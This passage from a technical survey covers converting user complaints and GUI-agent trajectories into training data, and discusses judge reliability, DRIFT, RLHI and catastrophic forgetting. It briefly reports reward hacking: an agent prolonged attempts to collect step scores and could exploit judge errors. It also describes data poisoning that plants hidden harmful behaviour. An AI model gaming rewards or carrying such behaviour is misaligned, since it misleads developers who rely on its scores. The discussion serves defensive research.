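MAI-UI also lets a two-billion-parameter model meant for the phone share a task with a 32-billion-parameter model on a server. Every few steps, the smaller model checks whether its attempt still fits the user's instruction. If the attempt has gone wrong and no private information is involved, the smaller model summarizes the error and hands the task to the larger one.

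On AndroidWorld, the small model finished about 40% of the tasks without help, and this arrangement improved its success rate by about a third. Leaving the error summary out of the hand-over lowered the success rate by 6.9 percentage points.

Such a summary could serve as a feedback record, since it describes what the small local model did and why that failed. But the privacy rule would leave gaps in the collection. In one example, the small model kept tapping a login button without entering a password. The rule blocked the hand-over, and the model eventually recovered on its own. A developer who gathered feedback only from hand-overs would get few examples of trouble with passwords or payments, where mistakes can be especially harmful.

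### Real iPhone apps on virtual devices

Apple researchers Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, trained an agent on virtual iOS devices in the cloud, with real apps and Apple accounts. This setup falls between emulators with stand-in apps and physical phones. The system saves a copy of each prepared device, restores it in about ten seconds after an attempt, and can run 512 attempts at once.

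Judge models supply all the scores for these attempts, because they can assess a task without a worked solution. After each action, Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the task, the action history, the agent's reasoning, and screenshots from before and after. It can give one of three verdicts:

- Success (+1): the screen shows progress, and the agent's reasoning matches what is on it. Lucky progress after the agent has imagined a button that isn't there does not qualify.
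- Failure (0): the action made no useful progress, or the agent repeated something that had already failed.
- Overcomplete (−2): the agent carried on after it had finished the task.

When the attempt ends, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the last three screenshots, the full list of actions and the earlier verdicts. An agent earns 2 points for completing the task and loses 1 for falsely claiming to have completed it. An agent that did everything correctly until a paywall or captcha stopped it earns half a point. If an app failed to load or the connection dropped, the researchers leave the attempt out of training, since the agent was not at fault. They also gave later step scores less weight after an early agent learned to prolong its attempts to collect more step scores.

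On a test with real iOS apps, the agent's success rate was 16.7% before reinforcement learning. It rose to 21.6% with final verdicts alone and to 32.4% with both final and step verdicts. On AndroidWorld, which was new to the agent, the corresponding figures were 4.7%, 19.8% and 32.8%.

The Android result is the better evidence that the judges' scores were useful, because AndroidWorld uses programs to check whether the agent succeeded. The iOS test also relies on a model to decide this, so the agent could in principle have learned to exploit mistakes that such models share. However, on a third test, with artificial iOS apps and more complex tasks, the same training with step verdicts lowered the success rate from 4.5% to 2.3%.

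### Physical phones

Many commercial apps detect emulators and do not run reliably on them, so developers who use only emulators collect few examples of the captchas, payment confirmations, expired logins and security blocks that real phones run into. Xiaomi uses hundreds of physical phones and dozens of tablets, from nearly ten brands, and its phones cover 100 of the most heavily used apps. It also uses hundreds of virtual devices for apps that work well on them.

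Physical phones are harder to manage than emulators because a phone may go offline, lose its login or trigger an app's security rules at any moment. In Xiaomi's system, each idle phone reports its condition and requests a task, and the scheduler assigns one only if the phone is fit to run it.

Xiaomi collected about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption. The agent learns from them to close an advertisement and continue, but to stop at a captcha and return control to the user. An agent trained only on uninterrupted tasks would have little basis for telling these cases apart.

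Xiaomi collects failed attempts from internal tests, limited releases and the logs of the released product. It first removes account names, phone numbers and order numbers. Annotators then correct only the first important mistake in each attempt, because most later ones follow from it. For example, an agent that opens the wrong product page can buy the wrong product even if it does every later step correctly.

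Human correction is slow, so Xiaomi also uses a teacher model that scores each step as the agent works. After several low scores in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, corrects the attempt and returns control. The resulting trajectory contains the mistake, an explanation of it and a way to recover, all of which are rare in recordings of successful attempts.

### Emulator scores and physical-phone scores

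Xiaomi tested its agent and several others on AndroidWorld's emulators and on RealMobile, its own set of 100 tasks on physical phones. Some of the success rates differ enormously:

| Model | AndroidWorld (emulators) | RealMobile (physical phones) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5, 30 billion parameters | 77.6% | 21.0% |
| MAI-UI, 8 billion parameters | 70.7% | 33.0% |
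| Seed 1.8 | 70.7% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2% | 24.0% |

MAI-UI and Seed 1.8 score the same on emulators, but Seed 1.8 completes about twice as many tasks on physical phones. A developer who tested them only on emulators would miss this difference.

Xiaomi's lead in the table may not come from practice on physical phones. Xiaomi designed RealMobile around 14 popular apps and its own users' requests, and it also trained its agent mainly on popular apps. More than half the tasks involve several apps. The other models may therefore have struggled as much with unfamiliar apps or longer tasks as with real phones. Xiaomi's agent practised on both emulators and phones, so its score cannot show the effect of either alone.

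Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 85.0% on RealMobile, higher than Xiaomi's agent. In Duan and colleagues' set-up, it completed only 60.8% of AndroidWorld. The two teams ran the model differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that tests on physical phones are always harder. The safer conclusion is that success on emulators does not reliably predict success on phones, so developers need to measure both.

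### How often automatic labels match people's

Developers can check a judge by having people label some of the same cases. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolCUA* for a desktop agent that can click through an app or call a tool, such as a command that changes a whole spreadsheet column at once. They automatically labeled whether tools help with a task by having a model attempt it repeatedly with and without tools and comparing the success rates. The automatic labels matched people's on 91.7% of 60 tasks that benefit from tools and on 80.0% of 40 tasks that do not.

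These percentages are based on only 55 and 32 tasks, respectively, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96% for the first class and from 65% to 90% for the second. The labels are also about whether tools are worth using, so the audit does not measure how well a judge recognises a successful attempt. During training, the agent gets a bonus for following the label only if it completes the task, which limits the harm from a wrong label.

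Another audit in the same work comes closer to judging next states. The researchers had a model invent tool calls that could replace recorded sequences of clicks. A model then compared each call's expected effect with the screenshot that followed, and accepted 82.5% of the calls. People agreed with 93 of 100 acceptances, but also judged 14 of 50 rejected calls to be correct. At these rates, the model had rejected about 6% of all the correct calls.

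Two of the phone systems have figures for whole attempts:

| Source | What the automatic label decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* | Whether the agent completed every part of a task (320 attempts) | 94% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether an attempt succeeded, by program checks and a judge model | 83% |
| Hu and colleagues | Whether a task benefits from tools (60 that do) | 91.7% |
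| Hu and colleagues | Whether a task benefits from tools (40 that do not) | 80.0% |

The rates come from different tasks and questions, so they do not show which judge is more accurate. An overall agreement rate also does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly rejections of good attempts or acceptances of failed ones. This matters for training data because rejecting a good attempt loses the developer one example, while accepting a failed one may lead the model to learn to repeat the failure.

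The share of false successes depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures, and an agent makes 1,000 attempts:

| Agent's true success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 3% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but when the agent is weak, nearly a third of the attempts the judge accepts are failures. Automatic labels therefore need the most human checking on tasks the agent has barely begun to learn, which are also where the developer most needs new examples.

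## Checking feedback and converting it into training examples

A feedback record describes what happened. To train on it, a developer has to turn it into an input and one or more outputs that the model should become more or less likely to produce. Suppose that on Monday 2 March 2026 a phone's owner asks an agent to book a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai "next Friday". The log might look like this:

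| Step | Screen | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | The agent opens the rail app |
| 2 | Search page | The agent enters Beijing and Shanghai |
| 3 | Calendar | The agent selects Friday 6 March |
| 4 | List of trains | The agent selects the 9:00 |
| 5 | Payment page | The agent pays |
| – | Ticket for 6 March | The owner writes, "Wrong Friday, I need the 13th" |
| 6 | Ticket page | The agent taps "Change ticket" |
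| 7 | Calendar | The agent selects Friday 13 March |
| 8 | List of trains | The agent selects the 9:00 |
| 9 | Confirmation page | The agent confirms the change |

### Three training examples from one log

The simplest way to use the correction is to go back to step 3, where the mistake happened, and put the right date in place of the wrong one:

| Kind of example | Input | What the model trains on |
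|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The request, steps 1 and 2, and the calendar | Target: select 13 March |
| Preference pair | The same | Better: select 13 March. Worse: select 6 March |
| Scored trajectory | The request, then each screen and message as it arrived | Steps 1 and 2: +1. Step 3: −1. Steps 4 and 5: 0. Steps 6 to 9: +1 |

The scores in the last row are one reasonable choice among several. Steps 4 and 5 get 0 because the agent used the app correctly but was buying the wrong ticket. With a single score, the whole attempt would count as a success because the owner ended up with the right ticket, and training would reinforce the wrong date along with everything else.

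### When the correction contains new information

All three examples depend on information that is missing from their inputs. On a Monday, "next Friday" can mean the Friday of that week or of the following week, and the agent learned which one the owner meant only from the owner's complaint. The SFT example and the preference pair use that complaint to choose the target but omit it from the input. A model trained on many such examples would learn to guess. It might also learn that "next Friday" always means the later date, which would be wrong for other people.

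An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this matters. They took Chatbot Arena requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the complaint as well. A reward model then compared the two new answers. It preferred the complaint-guided answer 48% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but 19% of the time when given only the request. The guided answers responded to wishes that the original request did not contain.

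One remedy is to add the missing fact to the request. "Book a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai on Friday 13 March" makes 13 March a fair target. Another is to keep the request and change the target, so that the agent asks which Friday the owner means. The second is probably more useful here, because it teaches the agent what to do when a date is unclear.

Developers can also re-prompt a model with the extra information and use its response as a guide. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a method similar to OpenClaw-RL's, but with the user's follow-up message itself instead of hints. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, gets something else, and complains, "I said YES or NO only". The method works well for that complaint because the instruction was already in the request. In the train example, the same calculation would make "6 March" less likely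 for a reason the agent could not have known at the time.

*MAIGO* (2026) guards against this in conversations where users reveal their requirements gradually. It also compares two sets of token probabilities. For a reply in the middle of a conversation, the reference version receives only what the user has written so far. *MAIGO* leaves out the model's earlier replies because a faulty draft can cause errors in later answers. For the final reply, when every requirement is known, the reference version also receives a complete restatement of the task.

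A developer therefore has to check, for each correction, whether the agent could have avoided the mistake using information it had access to. If the owner's calendar listed a meeting in Shanghai on the 13th and the agent had permission to read it, choosing the 6th was avoidable. The original target is then fair, as long as the input includes the calendar entry.

### Checks before training

Developers first check for private data and duplicates. The booking log contains the passenger's name, identity number, payment details and ticket number, some of them only in screenshots. Developers can replace these with placeholders but must keep the two dates, because the correction makes no sense without them. Duplicates are often harder to spot than a log uploaded twice. Jin and colleagues removed conversations that began with a widely copied template for the image generator Midjourney. They also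 dropped users with more than 100 conversations, because programs often generated those users' messages.

The next step is to separate complaints from new requests. "I need the 13th" is a complaint, while "now book a hotel" is a new request. "Change it to the 13th, the meeting has moved" is harder to classify, because it asks for the same change as the complaint even though the first booking was correct. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the WildChat messages using the user's first request and a later one, but not the model's answer, which often shows whether the user had reason to complain.

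Automatic sorting has been unreliable. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message after the first in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were something else. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so a current one would probably do better, but developers should measure this on their own data.

The third check is whether the corrected result is right. For the train ticket, a program could confirm the route, date and time of day, and that the owner no longer holds the ticket for the 6th. An agent that bought a second ticket without changing the first would pass a check that looked only for a ticket on the 13th. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) combines a program with a judge model for this reason. The program checks the final state, and the judge removes attempts that succeeded by accident,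 repeated steps needlessly or did something unsafe.

Developers should then measure how well their judges agree, whether those are people or models. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each call 70 of 100 messages complaints, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

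κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa measures agreement between labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues labelled some conversations twice and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on what kind it was. Even careful readers disagree about a fair number of messages. A developer can send the disputed messages to another person or leave them out.

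Finally, developers should set aside whole users for testing, which shows how well the model works for new users. If they divide the examples at random, step 3 of the booking may end up in the training set and step 7 in the test set, and the model will be tested on a trip it has already trained on. The same person's other bookings also share stations, habits and phrases. Jin and colleagues instead measured how well a model adapts to someone whose history it has. For each of 100 users, they supplied the earlier conversations and tested the model on the last five.

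### Training on the content of complaints

A complaint can show which request the model handled badly and what the user wanted instead. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of information by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They used 20,000 conversations for each version.

They scored the results on two tests, both with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people for the purpose. WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users, of which they used 500. The results for training on WildChat conversations were:

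| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of the three training methods on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. With Chatbot Arena conversations, using the content helped Vicuna on MT-Bench, made no difference to Mistral, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Knowing which requests had gone badly did not help much either, since training on random requests gave slightly better WildBench scores.

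Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already detailed, so a model that has learned to fill in unstated wishes follows them less closely. This fits their comparison of answers, where guided answers did badly on the original request alone. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by rewriting the requests to include the complaints.

### DRIFT

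Another approach uses the answer that the user disliked as the rejected answer in a preference pair. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a labelled version of WildChat in which about 12% of conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% contain satisfaction. Because dissatisfied users are easier to find, the method is designed to need few satisfied ones.

It begins with 491 cases in which a user disliked one answer and liked its revision, and trains on those pairs. In each later round, the current model receives the conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve the answer. Its new answer is paired with the disliked one and treated as the better of the two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round. In the train example, the worse answer would be the agent's choice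 of 6 March, and the better answer would be whatever the current model chose after reading the complaint. No reward model or person checks that the new answer is better.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a form of iterative DPO in which the current model writes both answers, one with the complaint and one without it. The table also includes AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. Its length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

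| Qwen2.5 model | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |
| After two rounds of iterative DPO | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1 | 37.9 |

On WildBench, DRIFT gained about three points, nearly all of it after the first 491 pairs. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, those 491 pairs account for most or all of the improvement. Without length control, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about nine points for both models, so some of that larger gain probably came from longer answers.

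In iterative DPO, the two answers in each pair came from the same model and differed mainly in whether the model had read the complaint. Training on that difference made both models worse when Wang and colleagues used all the data. DRIFT's better answers were also written with access to the complaint, but its worse answers were real ones that users had disliked. Those answers came from older ChatGPT models, so some of DRIFT's gain may come from steering Qwen away from an older model's style, whatever the users complained about.

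### RLHI

Jin and colleagues combined complaints with what they knew about each user. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the first version, when a user's message contains feedback, the model revises its previous answer to take account of it. Its instructions are not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user wants that, and to follow safety rules even if the user suggests otherwise. The revised answer and the original form a preference pair. The input also includes a user profile of up to five points, such as a liking for statistics, that a language model has inferred from the user's past messages. The model then trains on the pairs with DPO.

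The second version doesn't require a complaint, so it can use requests that nobody followed up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on the ChatGPT answers in WildChat, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers between them. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's answers, and Llama may not have made the same mistakes. In the train example, "Wrong Friday" would stay in the conversation even if the new agent had chosen the 13th.

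To see what the users' feedback and profiles contributed, Jin and colleagues also trained versions without them. In their own test, OpenAI's o3 model decides whether each user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
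| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with a profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

RLHI reached a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval with user profiles and 77.0% without them, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model and the training method. This is reasonable, since AlpacaEval doesn't test for individual users' preferences. On the test with real users' histories, complaints added about six points and profiles about three. Ten human judges preferred each version of RLHI to the starting model nearly three-quarters of the time.

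For reasoning, Jin and colleagues had no suitable real conversations, so they simulated users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked the wrong steps. The simulated user pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it, and the model rewrote its solution. Average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated complaints largely avoid the problem of new information, because a solver could have found the error from the question alone. They were more accurate than most real ones would be, because they came from expert labels.

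Filtering made the biggest difference. Rewriting improved the model by 23.4 points on the user test and 17.7 on standard tests with filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The filter dropped any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. It also dropped pairs in which the original answer was very short or very bad, or in which the two scores were far apart, since these are often signs of an unclear request. Most of the benefit of using complaints in RLHI therefore depended on a reward model accurate enough to filter out the unhelpful ones.

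### People who misreport

People may also misreport on purpose because their answers affect their pay or influence. Hao and Duan (2026) study this problem in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. In their model, a platform such as a navigation app asks several workers which of two answers is right, for example whether a road is congested. Each worker reports a probability. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and trains its model on the result with DPO. It later learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each worker's weight.

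A badly designed adjustment rewards lying. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion and honestly reports 0.6 will get 0.5 if the road is congested and 0 if it is clear, an average of 0.3. If the same worker exaggerates and reports 0.8, the weight is 1 if the road is congested and 0 if it is clear, which doubles the average to 0.6.

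Some standard methods estimate the truth from the workers' own reports, so a worker can gain weight by copying the majority. The Hedge method uses the real outcome but shrinks weights exponentially with the error, which still rewards exaggeration. Taking the median discourages lying but never gives the most accurate worker extra influence.

Hao and Duan instead multiply each worker's weight by

1 − α × (report − outcome)²

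where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small number that sets how quickly weights fall. With this rule, honesty pays. The worker who believes 0.6 and reports it can expect a squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 0.8 raises this to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, so the worker loses more weight on average.

Hao and Duan also prove a limit on how much the platform loses by not knowing in advance who the best worker is. Over T rounds with N workers, its total squared error exceeds the best worker's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 5 workers, the limit is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.04 after 5,000. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel was in use, and their method did better than the alternatives.

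The rule needs an outcome that the platform can check. If the check is sometimes wrong, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, an error rate of 2% adds at most 0.04 to the average error per round. The rule could work for feedback on whether a train was late, but no sensor can measure whether an answer was polite or a summary was clear. A developer has to rely on agreement among judges for those questions, and a worker can exploit that by guessing what the others will say.

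### Poisoned feedback

The guarantee also assumes that workers want influence for its own sake, but someone who wants to damage the model may be willing to lose influence to do it. Research on data poisoning has found that a small share of bad training data can give a model a harmful behavior that appears only in certain situations. Average test scores may barely change, so a developer who checks only those can miss the behavior.

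The ordinary checks help somewhat. A program can check the ticket's date without relying on the honesty of the user who complained about it. Limiting how many records each person can contribute makes an attack harder, as does requiring several unconnected users to report the same problem before it affects training. Removing duplicates can catch coordinated messages with the same wording. Developers should also keep a link from every training example to its source, so they can retrain without a suspicious account's records.

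Safety rules need to apply regardless of what users ask for, as in the instructions for RLHI's rewrites. These rules also cover users who praise a chatbot for a harmful answer without intending to poison its training data. These measures can't stop every attack, because an attacker can use several accounts and write varied, plausible complaints.

### From a trajectory to single steps

Phone agents usually train on one step at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, give a simple way to divide a trajectory. Each action becomes one SFT example, whose input is the task, a text description of all earlier actions, and the current screenshot. Earlier screenshots are left out to save memory. The nine actions in the train log would give nine examples, and training would minimise

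L = −Σ ln π(aₜ | u, sₜ, hₜ)

where u is the task, sₜ the current screen, hₜ the history and aₜ the action at step t.

Steps 3 and 5 don't belong in the training data. Step 3 is the mistake, and in step 5 the agent paid for a ticket without confirming an unclear date. Steps 6 to 9 are good examples as they stand, provided that the history includes the owner's message, because without it selecting the 13th would be a guess.

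The log also gives eight transitions, each made up of a screen, an action and the next screen. Before fine-tuning a model on tasks, Liu and colleagues train it to predict the next screen from the action, and the action from the two screens. Even the wrong tap is useful here, because it shows what happens when an agent selects 6 March. This extra stage raised the share of correct steps by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points on two sets of phone tasks. On desktop tasks, the gain was 2.3 to 6.2 points.

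### What failed attempts contain

Many developers keep only successful attempts, which is simple but wasteful. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 failed attempts at desktop tasks with successful ones. In 78 of the failures, the agent carried out some of the same sequences of actions as in a success, and about 39% of all the steps in the failed attempts were valid. If failed attempts averaged 15 steps, discarding 1,000 of them would lose nearly 6,000 valid steps.

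Chen and colleagues nevertheless train only on successes. Their system gives each attempt a single score, and applying a failing score to every step would penalize the valid steps too. They split each successful attempt into steps and multiply the attempt's reward by one minus the agent's success rate on that task. A success on a task the agent completes 20% of the time therefore counts four times as much as one on a task it completes 80% of the time.

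Keeping only successes also leaves few examples of recovery from mistakes, a gap that Xiaomi's teacher model helps to fill. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation* collects such examples in a similar way. An agent starts a task that it usually fails, and after 1 to 20 steps a copy of the same model takes over. The copy has notes, based on earlier attempts, about what to aim for, which mistakes to avoid and how to tell when the task is finished. If the copy succeeds, its steps become training examples. The earlier steps stay in the input as history, but the model is not trained to repeat them, which gave better results than training on the full attempt.

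After several rounds of this process, an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard set of desktop tasks rose from 32.7% to 55.1%. When the trained model took over partway through tasks that the original model had failed, it finished 39.2% of the time without any notes, compared with 18.9% before training. The training also included ordinary successful attempts, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to recovery examples. Steps 6 to 9 of the train log contain a recovery of this kind, which took no extra work to collect.

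When every attempt at a task fails, there is no successful attempt to copy, and methods that compare attempts provide no training signal if all the scores are the same. A diagnosis of what went wrong can still help. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives a teacher version of the model a diagnosis of each step, the screen or output that followed it, and the final result, but none of the agent's later actions. The diagnosis helped most. A teacher given only the screen or output scored 4.5 points lower, while one given only the diagnosis scored just 1 point lower.

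*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) turns failed attempts into short written lessons. The model that writes them receives the correct answer, to help it find the mistake, and a note on how the attempt failed. It must not put the answer in the lesson. If the attempt ran out of space, it may have been on the right track, so the lesson should be about getting to the answer sooner. If only the answer's format was wrong, the lesson should be about the format, since the reasoning may have been fine.

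## Supervised fine-tuning and what the model forgets

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to use a corrected answer. It often works quickly, but it can damage abilities unrelated to the new examples.

### The SFT loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

L = −Σ ln π(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens:

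| Token | Probability | Loss, −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Total | | 2.303 |

The total is also −ln(0.1), because the model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Dividing by three gives a mean loss of 0.768. Developers often train on the mean so that long answers don't count for more than short ones.

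The second token has the largest loss, and training changes its score the most. Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.75 for the second token and 0.20 for the third. As *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) explains in a study of robot models, SFT raises the probability of whatever is in the data, however unlikely it was before. An answer the model would almost never write therefore changes the model more than one it might have written anyway.

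### Which tokens count

A training example contains more text than the answer. The software usually leaves the rest out of the loss, which developers call masking. The model still receives the masked text as input but does not learn to produce it.

| | Conversation | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | System instructions, the user's messages, answers the user rejected | The task, earlier steps, screenshots, tool output |
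| Trained on | The accepted answer and the marker that ends it | The reasoning and action for the current step |

When a conversation includes a complaint about the model's first answer, that answer should stay in the input, because the complaint makes no sense without it. If the software doesn't mask the answer from the loss, the model trains on its own mistake.

Tencent's Hy Frontier Team describes the agent version in *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an agent that operates desktop computers. Each example is one step, as with the phone agents described earlier.

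The masked part still needs checking because the model can use anything in it. In recordings of people at work, a screenshot taken just before a click may already show the cursor over the right button, so a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. The Tencent team replaces such screenshots with earlier ones.

### Why SFT uses only accepted answers

The SFT loss can only make its targets more likely, so training on a rejected answer would teach the model to repeat it. The Tencent team keeps only trajectories in which a judge model found evidence for every required result.

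This discards useful information. In the earlier milk example, the agent added one carton with probability 0.50, added two with probability 0.30, and otherwise asked how many. If SFT raises the first probability to 0.70, the loss on that response falls to 0.357. The loss is the same whether the probabilities of adding two cartons and asking end at 0.20 and 0.10 or at 0.05 and 0.25. The second result is clearly better, since the agent has nearly stopped adding two cartons and asks more often. Preference training and reinforcement learning can use a record that the owner rejected two cartons to make that response less likely, but SFT cannot.

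### Nothing in the loss protects earlier abilities

The SFT loss depends only on the new examples. Unlike the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Two versions of a model that fit the new examples equally well have the same loss, even if one of them can no longer write code. Researchers call losing earlier abilities in this way catastrophic forgetting.

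*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows the problem in a simple mathematical model whose behaviour is a mixture of two bell curves, one for an old behaviour and one for a new one. When SFT uses only new examples, the best possible solution gives the old behaviour zero weight, even though the model could represent both. Including old examples prevents this.

Forgetting is less severe in real language models, because old and new tasks usually come with different requests and so don't compete directly for probability, and because training stops long before it reaches a perfect solution. The same work finds that reinforcement learning (RL) preserves the old behaviour, but the target it gives RL already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the result of such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the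 training method. Experiments on trained models are better evidence.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when SFT and RL train them to do a new task equally well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in a simulator.

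For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 or 0, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

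The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, because comparing single runs would have been unfair: a gentler run forgets less but may also learn less. As the new task improved, the old abilities stayed almost unchanged with RL but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a marked loss of old abilities. On the chemistry questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same SFT trade-off.

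To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a tiny network that classifies images. They first taught it a little about handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Then they trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many solutions, just as most requests to a language model have many good answers.

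The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. In the toy setting, a curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved had R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the relationship with KL divergence was weaker but still strong, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates.

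Their formula, KL(π₀ ‖ π), puts the original model first, the reverse of the order in the earlier carton table. This version grows large when training has nearly eliminated answers that the original model often gave. If the relationship holds, it is useful to developers because they can calculate the divergence on the new task's requests without listing everything the model could do before.

### The oracle labels

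If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, SFT should cause little forgetting when its targets are close to the model's existing outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with "oracle" labels, which are perfectly accurate on the toy task while staying as close as possible to the original network's outputs.

Suppose the original network, given an image of an even digit, assigns a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "8", 0.1 to "0" and 0.3 to odd digits. The oracle removes the odd digits and keeps the others in proportion, which gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The KL divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36. Labelling every even digit "0" would be just as correct, but its divergence would be −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30.

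Models trained with SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than models trained with RL. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL. So in the toy setting, the choice of labels mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. The researchers could calculate the oracle labels only because the task has ten possible labels, and nobody can do the same for all the acceptable answers to an ordinary request.

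RL tends to stay close to the original because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more likely. Another possible explanation is that RL also learns from wrong answers. To separate the two, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common RL method | The current model | Yes | Low |
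| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference method | Other models | Yes | High |

Rejected answers can therefore help a model learn what to avoid, but in this experiment it was on-policy data (answers written by the current version of the model) that protected the model's other abilities, not the rejected answers.

### Retaining by Doing

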